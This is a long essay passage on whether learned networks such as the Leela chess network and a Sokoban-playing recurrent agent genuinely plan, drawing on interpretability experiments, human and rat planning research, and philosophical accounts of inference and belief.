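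Handmade levels are simple, though. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and intervened on it in difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed the arrow under a box, the box went the new way in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without getting the box stuck. Changing the player's arrows had much less effect (7.1% and 20.7%), which suggests the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and fits the player's movements around that.

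Some of the failures may be signs of planning. The network tended not to follow an inserted arrow if the push would ruin the level, and once the researchers stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

### What the network does with extra time

If the network builds a route square by square, longer routes should take longer to build. Bush and colleagues tested this on the corridor trap, using corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed zero, one, two and three extra steps, respectively. In the decoded plans, a route grows backward from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the entrance, the plan to push the box into the entrance disappears.

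The DRC also sometimes walks the player in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and their team suspected that these circles give the network more time to compute. The decoded plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and then improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the network with an option to wait, which carried a smaller penalty than moving, and it replaced many circles with waiting. A few circles may be accidents, but most seem to be a learned way of delaying a move until the plan is ready.

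### How a route grows and dies

Probes show that a plan changes but don't identify the cause. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the process to the network's weights. Of the 96 channels in the DRC's three layers, they identified 59 as path channels, which store future moves. Each channel has one activation per square of the board. A high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square if they happen at different times.

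When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The network extends routes by applying the same small filters everywhere on the board. A filter for "right" passes activation from each square to the one on its right, where a box would be after a push to the right. The weights therefore encode how an action changes a position, which is part of a world model, although nobody programmed it in. Other filters pass activation backward from the targets, or from one direction to another so that a route can turn a corner. Walls put negative values into the path channels.

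The small level below is invented, and its outer walls are not drawn. B is the box, T is the target, and # is a wall. A plus sign marks a square with arrows both right and down, and × marks an impossible push.

```
     Start            Two routes         After pruning
   1 2 3 4 5           1 2 3 4 5           1 2 3 4 5
a  . . . . .        a  . . . . .        a  . . . . .
b  . B . . #        b  . + → × #        b  . ↓ . . #
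c  . . # # #        c  . ↓ # # #        c  . ↓ # # #
d  . . . . T        d  . → → → T        d  . → → → T
```

One route runs right from the box along row b, and another runs down and meets a route growing back from the target. Suppose "right" starts at 0.7 on both b2, the box's square, and b3, while "down" starts at 0.5 on b2. On b4 the wall makes the value of "right" −1.5. Suppose also that each square on the route adds 80% of the next square's value to its own. Then "right" on b3 changes from 0.7 to 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, and "right" on b2 changes from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. "Down" is now stronger on b2. Arrows for different directions on the same square suppress each other, so "right" disappears and the box goes down.

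The real network works on the same principle, but with many filters at once and a less tidy rule. The filters that extend a route also carry negative values back along it from a dead end. In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing backward from the target went straight on at a fork, turned, and ended at a wall. The negative value travelled back to the fork, and the route grew along the other branch until it met the route coming from the box. When Taufeeque, Tucker and their team forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network's route went through the wall instead.

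They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a route had suddenly weakened beside a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for the channels that store later moves, but in 48.9% for the short-term channels, which store the next few moves. They point out that negative values have other functions in the short-term channels, such as settling conflicts between directions.

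Four more networks, trained independently, developed the same kinds of channels and filters. The account still does not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a seemingly irrelevant change, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes changes the plan.

### Is pruning a kind of evaluation?

The Sokoban agent clearly forms plans and acts on them, so whether this counts as planning depends on the condition about evaluation. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their DRC does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and selecting the one with the highest value. They looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none, and they found no sign of two plans at the same time.

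In the later work, however, the researchers studied a level with two equally good routes. Both were active in the network at first, and then the slightly more active one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active. So the network can represent alternatives and select between them, which is search in the sense used for Leela.

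But the network selects by the strength of the activations, which reflect only some of the consequences. The researchers gave the network two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was two squares from completion, the network chose the longer route, although every extra step reduces the reward. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect sooner, and it does not represent their length as a penalty.

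Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless compare the activations to a value function, because targets add support to a route and obstacles remove it. The comparison is fair within limits. The network rejects a route because of where it would lead, and the experiment with the wall shows that this rejection causes the plan to change. The researchers also call the network a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning, but that label depends on counting this process as reasoning.

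In Sokoban, whether a route works matters far more than whether it is a few steps too long, so an evaluation that mostly checks whether a route works is crude but relevant. It satisfies the second condition as Bush and colleagues state it. Someone who requires a planner to score whole plans and choose the best would say the network falls short.

### The two networks side by side

Bush and colleagues mention the chess experiments only briefly. They say the experiments found evidence of look-ahead but did not test for a wider capacity to plan. The comparison below applies their conditions to both networks.

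| Condition | Leela | Sokoban agent | What recurrence adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms plans | Partly shown: in selected puzzles, activations contain later moves of one line, and sometimes of two | Yes: connected routes for several boxes, often dozens of steps long | A route can keep growing over several moves |
| Evaluates them by predicted consequences | Not shown: the network uses information about what a piece could do from a future square, but nobody has found it evaluating the resulting position | Yes, crudely: obstacles weaken a route and a stronger route replaces it | A problem at the far end of a route has time to affect its beginning |
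| Is guided by them | Good evidence: corrupting the information makes the right move less likely, but nobody has inserted a different plan | Strong evidence: the agent follows routes that researchers insert | One plan can guide many moves, whereas Leela starts afresh each time |

The differences in the table partly reflect how easy each network is to study. A Sokoban plan is a set of paths that can be drawn on the board, and no opponent interferes with it. A chess plan has to allow for different replies, and the same square may matter in several lines of play for different reasons. Leela might form fuller plans than anyone has yet decoded.

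Leela was also trained on targets produced by a tree search, whereas the DRC received only rewards. The DRC's route-building is therefore a clearer case of planning that arose without a planner to copy. However, the DRC keeps a separate set of activations for each square, which makes it especially well suited to a game played on a grid. When Bush and colleagues tried a DRC on a version of Pac-Man, they found little sign that it represented the player's whole future route. They did find information about the squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps, but they describe these results as very preliminary.

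The DRC makes three passes through three layers on each move, so it runs nine layers in sequence, fewer than Leela's 15. Recurrence lets it continue from where it left off on the previous move, and put off an irreversible push until it has a better plan. Leela can do neither, and the rules of chess would not let it wait anyway.

A network may be able to do a simple form of planning in a single forward pass, without recurrence. Bush and colleagues also examined a Sokoban agent with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrent connections. Their probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the player's movements up to about the sixteenth. In some levels, the decoded routes grew and changed from block to block, much as the DRC's do from one round of computation to the next. Inserting a different route in the first block usually changed what the agent did.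 These results are also preliminary.

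## How does this compare with planning in people and animals?

Whether Cruz's phrase "cognitive-like processes" fits Leela depends partly on how people and animals plan. Psychologists and neuroscientists know less about this than the phrase suggests, because nobody can watch a plan form in someone's head. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, explain that researchers mostly infer how people plan from their behaviour. Researchers write a computer model of how someone might plan, fit it to the person's choices, and check how well it predicts them.

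Kuperwajs and colleagues define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible actions and choosing the action with the highest expected value. This definition is stricter than the conditions Bush and colleagues applied to the Sokoban agent, and people often don't meet it either. In one experiment they review, the best sequence of choices included large early losses. People considered several branches but dropped those that looked unpromising. Leela makes a similar mistake when it drops a sound sacrifice, though the causes may be quite different.

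### Do strong chess players search more or recognise more?

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot proposed that strong chess players work through a tree of possible moves again and again, going a little deeper each time. He gave players prepared positions and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. The strong players searched no differently from the weaker ones. De Groot then asked players to memorise and rebuild positions, and the stronger players put more pieces on the right squares.

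In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon added a control in which they scrambled the pieces, often into illegal positions. Players rebuilt legal positions better than scrambled ones, so good general memory could not be the whole explanation. Chase and Simon suggested that players store positions as "chunks", small familiar patterns of pieces that each take up little memory.

Psychologists still disagree about whether search or recognition makes experts better. Some studies found a difference in search between experts and novices, and others didn't. Other experiments tried to impair search but not recognition by making people choose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards. Experts' play suffered more than novices', which suggests that experts had been relying on search. Like ablation, though, counting backwards may disrupt more than the experimenters intended. An intermediate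 proposal is that players go from novice to expert through better search, and from expert to grandmaster through better recognition.

p.b. and Jenner's dispute about Leela is largely the same dispute about a different player. If better pattern recognition is what makes a grandmaster, then showing that Leela relies on patterns would not make it unlike a grandmaster. Nor could anyone currently show a close match, because Kuperwajs and colleagues report that there is still no process-level theory of human planning in chess, meaning an account of the steps a player goes through. Psychologists have also found it difficult to build models that accurately predict an individual player's moves.

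### A game simple enough to model

Some psychologists have therefore turned to an easier game. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a version of noughts and crosses played on a four-by-nine board, where the first player to get four in a row wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can play it by working through them all.

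Their model of a human player makes a rough estimate of a position's value by counting useful patterns on the board, multiplying each count by a weight, and adding up the results with some random noise. Before each move, it ignores some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. It then builds a tree of possible moves, always extending the line that currently looks best for both players and dropping moves that look bad. In the team's example, one of Black's moves starts with a value of 2.3. When the model adds White's replies, the value falls to 0.3, which is what White's best reply leaves Black. The model then compares this move with the alternatives again before choosing which line to extend.

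The researchers fitted the model to 40 people who played against each other. It correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves not used in the fitting, far more than picking empty squares at random would. Removing the tree search, the patterns or the lapses made its predictions worse. The model also predicted, less accurately, how long people took over their moves. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares they looked at correlated with those included in the model's search (0.54 on average).

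To study expertise, the team had 30 people play five sessions against computer opponents. They defined planning depth as the length of the principal variation in the fitted model's tree. Depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Players' ratings rose by about 90 points between the first and last sessions, and the researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players' weights for the patterns did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games, depth grew by about one move per hundred games. These users did get better at weighting the patterns, perhaps because they started with worse weights than the people in the laboratory.

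The estimates depend on the model, however. It puts people's planning depth at four to six moves, more than players report or earlier studies found, partly because the model often keeps searching after its decision has settled. When the researchers added a rule to stop it earlier, the estimated depth fell, but the effect of expertise remained. Comparing these four to six moves with Cruz's seven therefore doesn't show that Leela looks further ahead than people do. Cruz's figure is a maximum from selected puzzles, whereas the human figure is an average from a model fitted to a different game.

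Van Opheusden and colleagues also tested memory, and found that better players were better at rebuilding specifically the patterns that the model uses to judge positions. Their explanation, which combines the two sides of the chess dispute, is that a player who recognises the important patterns faster can judge more positions in the same time, and therefore search deeper. If that is right, pattern recognition helps people look ahead, and finding a lot of it in Leela is little evidence either way about whether Leela also looks ahead.

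### When habit looks like planning

Behaviour can look planned when it isn't, even in an experiment designed to tell the difference. The best-known example is the two-step task, which *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes. A person chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while B usually leads to *b*. In each state the person makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward change gradually, so the person does better by continuing to learn.

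The informative trials are those with an unusual outcome. Suppose you choose A, end up in *b* by chance, and get a reward. If you learn by habit, you repeat A, because A was followed by a reward. If you plan, you notice that *b* has turned out well and that B is the better way to get there. A planner values an action by the states it is likely to lead to:

$$V(A) = 0.7\,V(a) + 0.3\,V(b)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that both states start with a value of 0.5 and the reward raises *b* to 0.6. Action A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and action B is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, so the planner switches to B. In the original study, people's choices looked like a mixture of planning and habit.

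Akam and colleagues showed in simulations that a more sophisticated habit can imitate a planner. They used a simplified task in which one state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap from time to time. An agent can do well by learning what to do after each kind of trial: choose A after a reward in *a* or a failure in *b*, and choose B after a reward in *b* or a failure in *a*. It switches after a rewarded detour just as a planner does, but never considers where its action will lead. A second agent estimated which state was currently better and had a fixed action for each possibility. It got as much reward as the planner and behaved very similarly. The researchers could tell these agents from a planner only with more detailed analyses, such as looking several trials back or comparing how well different models fitted the choices.

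In the original version of the task, planning brings no more reward than habit. The simulated planner got a reward on 55.7% of trials and the simple habit learner on 55.8%.

The task can also fail to detect planning. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, some apparently habitual choices may come from people who are planning with a mistaken idea of how the task works. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* compared patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe with people without that damage. The patients searched less deeply in four-in-a-row. In the two-step task, neither they nor the comparison groups showed any sign of planning, even though healthy adults can plan. Similarly, a network that fails one test of planning may still be able to plan.

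The traditional test for goal-directed action is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press one lever for one flavour of food and another lever for a different flavour. The experimenters then make one food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the levers. They then let the rat press the levers without giving it any food. If the rat predicts what each lever leads to, it should avoid the lever for the devalued food, even though pressing that lever has never had a bad result. Rats generally do this early in training, but after a lot of training they may press both levers regardless. So the same action can start out goal-directed and become a habit.

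Between habit and step-by-step planning lies the successor representation, which stores how often each later state can be expected to follow from the present one. The value of a state *s* is then

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

where *M* is the expected number of visits to a later state *s*′ and *R* is the reward there. Imagine a rat that has learned that turning left leads to the pantry 90% of the time and to the cellar 10% of the time, and that turning right does the opposite. If there is food worth 10 in the pantry and none in the cellar, left is worth 9 and right is worth 1. If the food moves to the cellar and the rat knows it, the values swap at once, without the rat simulating either route. But if somebody blocks the way to the pantry, the stored 90% is out of date, and left will look good until the rat learns otherwise.

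A chess network might similarly store where a type of sacrifice tends to lead, and use this without working through the moves in order. Kuperwajs and colleagues treat the successor representation and step-by-step simulation as two ends of a continuum, which fits Jenner's view that there is no clear boundary between broad patterns and look-ahead. The blocked passage example also shows why Bush and colleagues' use of new walls was a good test. Stored predictions about the old layout would have kept the Sokoban agent on its old route, but the agent found another.

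### Sweeps in the rat hippocampus

Researchers can look for planning inside a rat's brain. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Once researchers know where each cell fires, they can decode a position from the cells' activity, much as a probe decodes a square from a network's activations. The decoded position is usually where the rat is, but when the rat pauses at a fork in a maze, it moves ahead of the rat along the possible paths.

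Place cells fire in time with the theta rhythm, which has about 6 to 12 cycles per second, and each of these sweeps fits within one cycle. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that rats' hippocampal activity alternated between two upcoming paths about eight times a second, which looks like an animal comparing its options. Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* notes that the alternation became stronger as the rats approached the fork but did not seem to control directly which path they took.

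Later recordings gave a reason to doubt that sweeps are plans. The sweeps might instead just scan the surroundings. *Left-right-alternating theta sweeps in the entorhinal-hippocampal spatial map* (2024) found that they also occur in rats moving freely, and that they alternate between left and right in a regular pattern. This alternation would make a rat seem to consider both arms of a fork simply because one is on its left and the other on its right.

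A maze in which rats cannot head straight for their goal helps to separate these possibilities. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed recordings from five rats in a maze of 61 hexagonal platforms. A rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring ones rise, and then has to step onto one of them. The rats knew where the food was but often had to take an indirect route. Across more than 137,000 sweeps, the decoded position tended to move towards the remembered goal, whichever way the rat was facing or moving. When the food was in a new place, the sweeps favoured the new location in the four rats that learned to go there. (The fifth kept heading for the old one.)

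The sweeps also pointed to the goal more consistently before correct choices than before incorrect ones. This is the study's best evidence that they matter for behaviour, but it is a correlation from only five animals. The sweeps didn't predict which way the rat would move next. They seem to represent the destination, which a planner needs to know, but not the sequence of steps to get there.

Mesa (2026), in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, reports that this and two other recent studies point to a compromise in which rats scan from side to side by default, but their sweeps turn towards a target when they are pursuing something. In one of the other studies, rats chased food hanging from a string, and the sweeps narrowed towards the food even when it was out of reach. The neuroscientist David Redish, who was not involved, told Mesa that the current theory treats goal-directed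 sweeps as "some sort of planning" signal. Edvard Moser, whose team ran the string experiment, is tempted to call them attention. He thinks they may serve short-distance planning, but says that planning in general involves more than a sweep provides.

Neuroscientists have had similar doubts about replay, in which place cells fire in sequence while a rat rests. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* plotted where replay occurred in a maze in which rats could be shocked in one arm. Most of it happened at the main reward site between trials, and very little at the point where the rats had to choose. Replaying a sequence of future places is therefore not enough to show that an animal is planning.

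### If rats plan, why not networks?

Neuroscientists say that a rat plans when they can decode future places from its brain activity and find that these places are related to its choices. Interpretability researchers use similar methods to decode future moves from a network, and they find that the network's choices depend on those moves. If the evidence justifies saying that the rat plans, it should also justify saying that the network does, unless some difference between rats and networks matters.

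The internal evidence for planning is stronger in the networks than in animals. Researchers can read every activation in Leela, whereas Yu and colleagues recorded about 105 place cells per rat. Researchers have also intervened on the stored information in both networks, but Yu and colleagues leave a causal test of the sweeps to future work. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that silencing the rat hippocampus with a drug reduced planning in a rodent version of the two-step task. But that is more like disabling a large part of a network than changing its stored information about one future move.

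However, the case for planning in rats also rests on their behaviour. Long before anyone decoded a sweep, the psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats that had freely explored a maze could later use what they had learned to reach a goal efficiently. This finding and the devaluation experiments gave researchers reason to think that rats plan, and the sweeps then suggested how they might do it. Leela's behaviour is much weaker evidence of planning, because a good move may come from recognising a pattern. The parity argument therefore works only if the networks share more with rats than activity from which possible futures can be decoded.

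Behavior can be flexible about means or about ends. The Sokoban agent is flexible about means, since it finds another route when a wall appears. Leela's record is weaker, as p.b.'s composed problems show. Devaluation tests flexibility about ends, and neither network has passed anything like it. Giving Leela helpmates, as p.b. suggested, could be such a test, but further training would make the result harder to interpret, because the lever experiment tests what a rat does before it has any practice with the new values. For a fair equivalent on a network with fixed parameters, researchers would probably have to train it from the start to take its goal as an input, then give it combinations of goals and positions it had never seen.

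Rats also share an evolutionary history with us. Yu and colleagues note that theta rhythms and cells resembling place cells occur across mammals. People can report that they plan, so when researchers find related activity in a related brain, it is reasonable to suspect a related function. This argument doesn't apply to neural networks, and training Leela on the results of a search doesn't make it apply. But shared ancestry matters most when researchers can't see how a system works. Taufeeque and colleagues used the Sokoban agent's weights to trace how it extends and abandons routes, so researchers have less need to guess how it works from its origins.

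A planner also needs a goal. A rat's behavior shows what it wants in many ways, without anyone decoding its brain: it works for food, avoids food that has made it ill, and goes to a new place when the food moves. The evidence that the Sokoban agent has a goal is narrower: it tended not to follow inserted pushes that would ruin the level. It is harder to say whether Leela is trying to win, or trying to do anything, because it learned to predict a search's choices and sometimes drops a winning sacrifice.

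The parity argument is therefore fairly convincing for the Sokoban agent, at least under Bush and colleagues' definition of planning. For Leela, it supports a more modest claim. Anyone who accepts that a rat's hippocampus represents places the rat has not yet reached should accept that Leela represents moves it has not yet played. Someone could also argue the reverse, that if decoded moves don't show planning in Leela, sweeps alone don't show it in rats. Many neuroscientists would agree, since, as Redish told Mesa, they have spent the past 30 years arguing about what sweeps are for.

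### Thinking longer where it pays

The clearest difference between people and Leela is in how they use time. A person can recapture a piece at once and then spend ten minutes on the next move. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) used data from 12.5 million Lichess games to examine whether players spend that time sensibly.

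Researchers have measured how much a chess position rewards thought. According to *Science of Chess*, a column on chess.com, they used the engine Stockfish to find the best move with a very shallow search (depth 1) and again with a much deeper one (depth 15). They then evaluated both moves with the deeper search and took the difference as the value of thinking. This value is zero if the shallow search already finds the right recapture, but large if it takes a pawn and misses a move that wins a rook. Players spent more time on positions where thinking was more valuable, and this effect was larger among stronger players.

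Brain recordings suggest that people adjust what they simulate as well as how long they take. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* that people's brains replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more useful. The steps in such sequences are 40 to 200 milliseconds apart, according to Kuperwajs and colleagues. Other recordings show a slower simulation, at about 800 milliseconds per step, which may be closer to what people experience as thinking ahead.

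Leela's network cannot spend longer on a hard position, so a forward pass is more like a strong player's first impression than their considered choice. The full engine is more like the considered choice because its external search can examine more positions when it has more time.

Planning is possible with a fixed amount of computation. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move and used a model to estimate that they planned about five moves deep, slightly deeper when they had longer. The extra time did not make them play better, but they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which may have cancelled out the benefit of deeper planning. However, a planner with a fixed amount of computation can't decide to think longer about a position that deserves it. Psychologists treat that decision as a separate problem, because a planner with limited time has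 to choose whether to extend its tree of moves and in which direction.

When the Sokoban agent walks in circles, its plan is usually still poor and more computation is likely to help. This somewhat resembles how the chess players spend their time.

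## Would it count as reasoning or cognition on the main philosophical accounts?

Comparing the networks with people and rats shows where they are alike, but whether the likeness is enough depends on what reasoning and cognition require. Philosophers have proposed very different requirements. Experiments could show that a network meets some of them, but others would rule out Leela and the Sokoban agent whatever researchers found inside.

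### Taking one thing to support another

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, argues that people infer something only if they take their premises to support their conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. For example, someone might remember that it rained last night, know that the streets are wet if it rained, and conclude that the streets are wet. The first two beliefs cause the third, but he argues that this is not enough for inference. A habitual depressive might think "I am having so much fun" and at once think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but the depressive has not inferred the second from the first.

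In the knight puzzle, the premise would be that the rook can give checkmate on h4, and the conclusion that the knight should go to g6. The patching and ablation experiments are good evidence that information stored about the rook's square raises the probability of the knight move. The depressive also has this kind of causal link. To meet the taking condition, Leela would have to represent the rook move as a reason for the knight move, and favour the knight move because of that. None of the experiments tests for this. An attention head links the two moves by carrying information from h4 to g6, but as far as anyone knows, nothing in Leela represents how they are connected.

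Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, goes further and excludes machines outright. He argues that in the kind of inference that matters in epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief), thinkers make the premises their reason for the conclusion, and we can judge whether that reason is good and hold them responsible for reasoning well or badly. Nobody holds a computer responsible for its reasoning, he argues; at most we blame its designers, builders or users. He also excludes the unconscious processing of the human visual system, and probably all non-human animals. One of his examples is the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing so for animals it has learned are harmless.

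On this account Leela does not reason, and a better experiment on its look-ahead would not change that. But Boghossian writes that it is up to us to say what we are interested in, and he grants that a looser notion of reasoning, as a transition that depends on content, may well fit what happens in animals and machines. So someone who says that Leela reasons in the looser sense is not contradicting him.

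### Carroll's tortoise

The taking condition faces a regress problem that goes back to a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. In it, a tortoise accepts two premises but refuses the conclusion until Achilles adds a third, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. Once Achilles adds it, the tortoise wants a fourth, that if all three are true, so is the conclusion, and this never ends. Similarly, if taking is one more belief that a thinker has to reason from, every inference requires another inference first.

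So at some point a reasoner has to get from premises to conclusion without consulting anything further. People's reasoning therefore has to end in steps that are not themselves reasoning. Even if Leela's attention heads only pass numbers from square to square, that doesn't show that Leela isn't reasoning.

In his earlier paper, Boghossian concluded that we cannot explain following a rule of inference in simpler terms. By 2018 he thought the regress could be stopped. He suggests that we can just see that certain premises support a conclusion, and that this can guide us directly. A tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left guides the stroke in the same way, with no reasoning in between.

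McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, and Wright (2012) would rather give up the taking condition. One reason McHugh and Way give is that children seem able to reason before they have the concept of a reason. McHugh and Way distinguish taking something to be support, which means representing it as support, from treating it as support, which means using it in a way that would be appropriate only if it were. Leela plausibly treats the rook move as support for the knight move, but the depressive also treats fun as support for gloom, so treating something as support is not enough for reasoning. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* allows that reasoners may have to treat their premises as support, but only "in the trivial sense" that they infer from them. That leaves open what makes a step an inference. McHugh and Way also limit inference to what a person does, so they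 would not count Leela as reasoning merely because it treats one move as support for another.

### Two weaker conditions

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, uses a disposition to explain the link between premises and conclusion. He holds that to reason is to follow a rule, which means acting on a disposition to do something and for it to seem right to you. Part of its seeming right is that you are open to correction. If someone asks you for nine sixes and you answer 54, you are also disposed to withdraw that answer if you check it, perhaps by taking 6 from 60, and get a different result. This doesn't apply when someone asks you to pick a number at random, because there is nothing to check. Boghossian had rejected dispositional accounts because they seem to leave only some thoughts causing others. Broome replies that this more complicated disposition is more than that.

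Leela's network has dispositions but no way of checking them, since running it again on the same position produces the same probabilities. The engine's external search does check the network's proposals, and in the forgotten puzzles it nearly always overturns them, but programmers wrote that search. The Sokoban agent comes closer to checking its own dispositions, because with more computation it abandons a route that leads nowhere. On Broome's account, though, the route would have to seem right to the agent relative to a particular rule that it could tell apart from others. It's hard to say what would count as evidence of this in a network.

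In *Inferential Transitions* (2017), Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require neither taking nor awareness, so one might expect the networks to do well by their standard. They describe an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q". The researchers then flashed "p" for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images so that nobody consciously saw it. This made people readier for "q", but flashing "q" did not make them readier for "p". Association should have worked in both directions, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that people made a logical inference without noticing.

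They do require that the states have parts arranged like the words of a sentence, and that the system goes from one state to the next because this arrangement fits a logical rule. A machine built to go from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would not be inferring, because its rule is about rain and streets. By this standard, neither game network has been shown to infer. The filter that extends a Sokoban route encodes a rule about boxes, and whatever L12H12 does is specific to chess. To show that Leela infers, researchers would have to find that it stores "if the pawn takes, the rook gives mate" and "the pawn will take" as separate items and combines them by a process that would work as well on other contents.

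One could object that this is too strict even for people. We seem able to infer that an apple is coloured because it is red, without using a logical rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this is an inference only if the person also uses the thought that red things are coloured, which makes it an ordinary case of "if p then q". Otherwise, they say, it is an association, which conditioning should be able to break. This reply can be tested in people, but it is less useful for a network whose parameters no longer change, because such a network cannot be conditioned.

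### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 account of planning is about what follows once you have made a decision. Suppose you decide on Monday to take the train to Paris on Friday. You now have a further problem to solve, which is getting a ticket. You turn down a lunch in London on Friday because it would conflict. You don't reconsider the trip every morning, though you would if you heard about a strike. Bratman argues that people need plans like this because they have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later. Such a plan is a commitment to going, which is more than knowing how you could get there. It limits the options you take seriously and persists unless something gives you reason to reconsider. It can also be partial, since you can settle on Friday's train without having chosen a seat.

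Leela has no commitments of this kind. Once the pawn has taken the knight, Leela plays the rook to h4 because a new forward pass favours the move, and nothing remains from the pass that chose the sacrifice. The original network also receives the previous seven positions, but reconstructing a plan from them would differ from having kept to it. A person who has started one of two equally good attacks can continue just because they have already chosen it, whereas Leela has to evaluate the position again.

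Taufeeque and colleagues showed, by erasing the path channels between steps, that the Sokoban agent carries its plan forward and depends heavily on doing so. Its plans also seem partial in roughly Bratman's sense, because the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and fits the player's steps around that.

It is less clear whether the agent's plans resist reconsideration. When Bush and colleagues opened a shortcut partway through a level, the agent changed its route in only three of five cases. The other two look like failures if the test is whether the agent evaluates its plans, but on Bratman's account they might show the normal stability of a plan. Researchers could find out by opening shortcuts of various lengths and comparing the agent with a copy whose stored plan they have just erased. If the copy takes a small shortcut and the original doesn't, the stored plan is keeping the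 original on its route. If the original still switches when the saving is large, its plan is stable without being rigid.

A defender of Bratman could object that even this would fall short, because people whose plans conflict have made a mistake by their own standards and can recognise it. In the Sokoban agent, arrows for different directions suppress each other, which makes its plans more consistent, but the agent doesn't recognise that they should be consistent. The objection seems right, but a network that fails Bratman's condition may still plan in the less demanding sense that Bush and colleagues use. Bratman was describing the kind of planning that people do, and he accepted that simpler creatures can act for purposes without it.

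### The queen that comes out early

Daniel Dennett bases his account of belief and desire on prediction, and chess programs are his standard example. *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. We can take the physical stance and work from the state of its parts and the laws of nature, though people seldom try this because a computer has too many parts. We can take the design stance and rely on knowing how the program works. Or we can take the intentional stance, where we assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, work out what it would then be rational to do, and expect it to do that. In his later work, Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance, over a wide range of cases, really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact to discover about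 whether it has them.

The intentional stance works fairly well for Leela. Leela solves most ordinary puzzles, so "it will find the winning move" is usually a good prediction. That prediction is poor when the winning move is a sacrifice, but we can improve it by also attributing to Leela too much concern for its king's safety.

That addition resembles a remark Dennett reported in the 1970s. A programmer had complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the program contained no statement to that effect, and the habit emerged from instructions about other things. Dennett concluded that a system can have a belief without containing any particular item that expresses it.

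Learned look-ahead reverses the queen example, where behaviour justified the description but nothing inside matched it. Researchers found information about the rook's move to h4 inside Leela, but the knight move does not show whether Leela expected the rook move, since a network that only recognised patterns could have played the same knight move. On Dennett's account, the information shows that Leela expects the rook move only if describing Leela that way also helps us predict what it does. The description helps a researcher who is about to interfere with h4, but adds little for someone who is only watching the game.

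The usual objection to this account is that it is too generous. On this account, the chess computers of 1971 had beliefs, and even a thermostat has a very simple kind of belief. Dennett accepted this about the thermostat, but pointed out that the account still excludes some things, such as a lectern. We can predict that a lectern will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to, and supposing that it does adds nothing. Still, before anyone looked inside Leela, a Dennettian could have said that it had beliefs about chess, so the discovery of look-ahead can affect only which beliefs we attribute to it.

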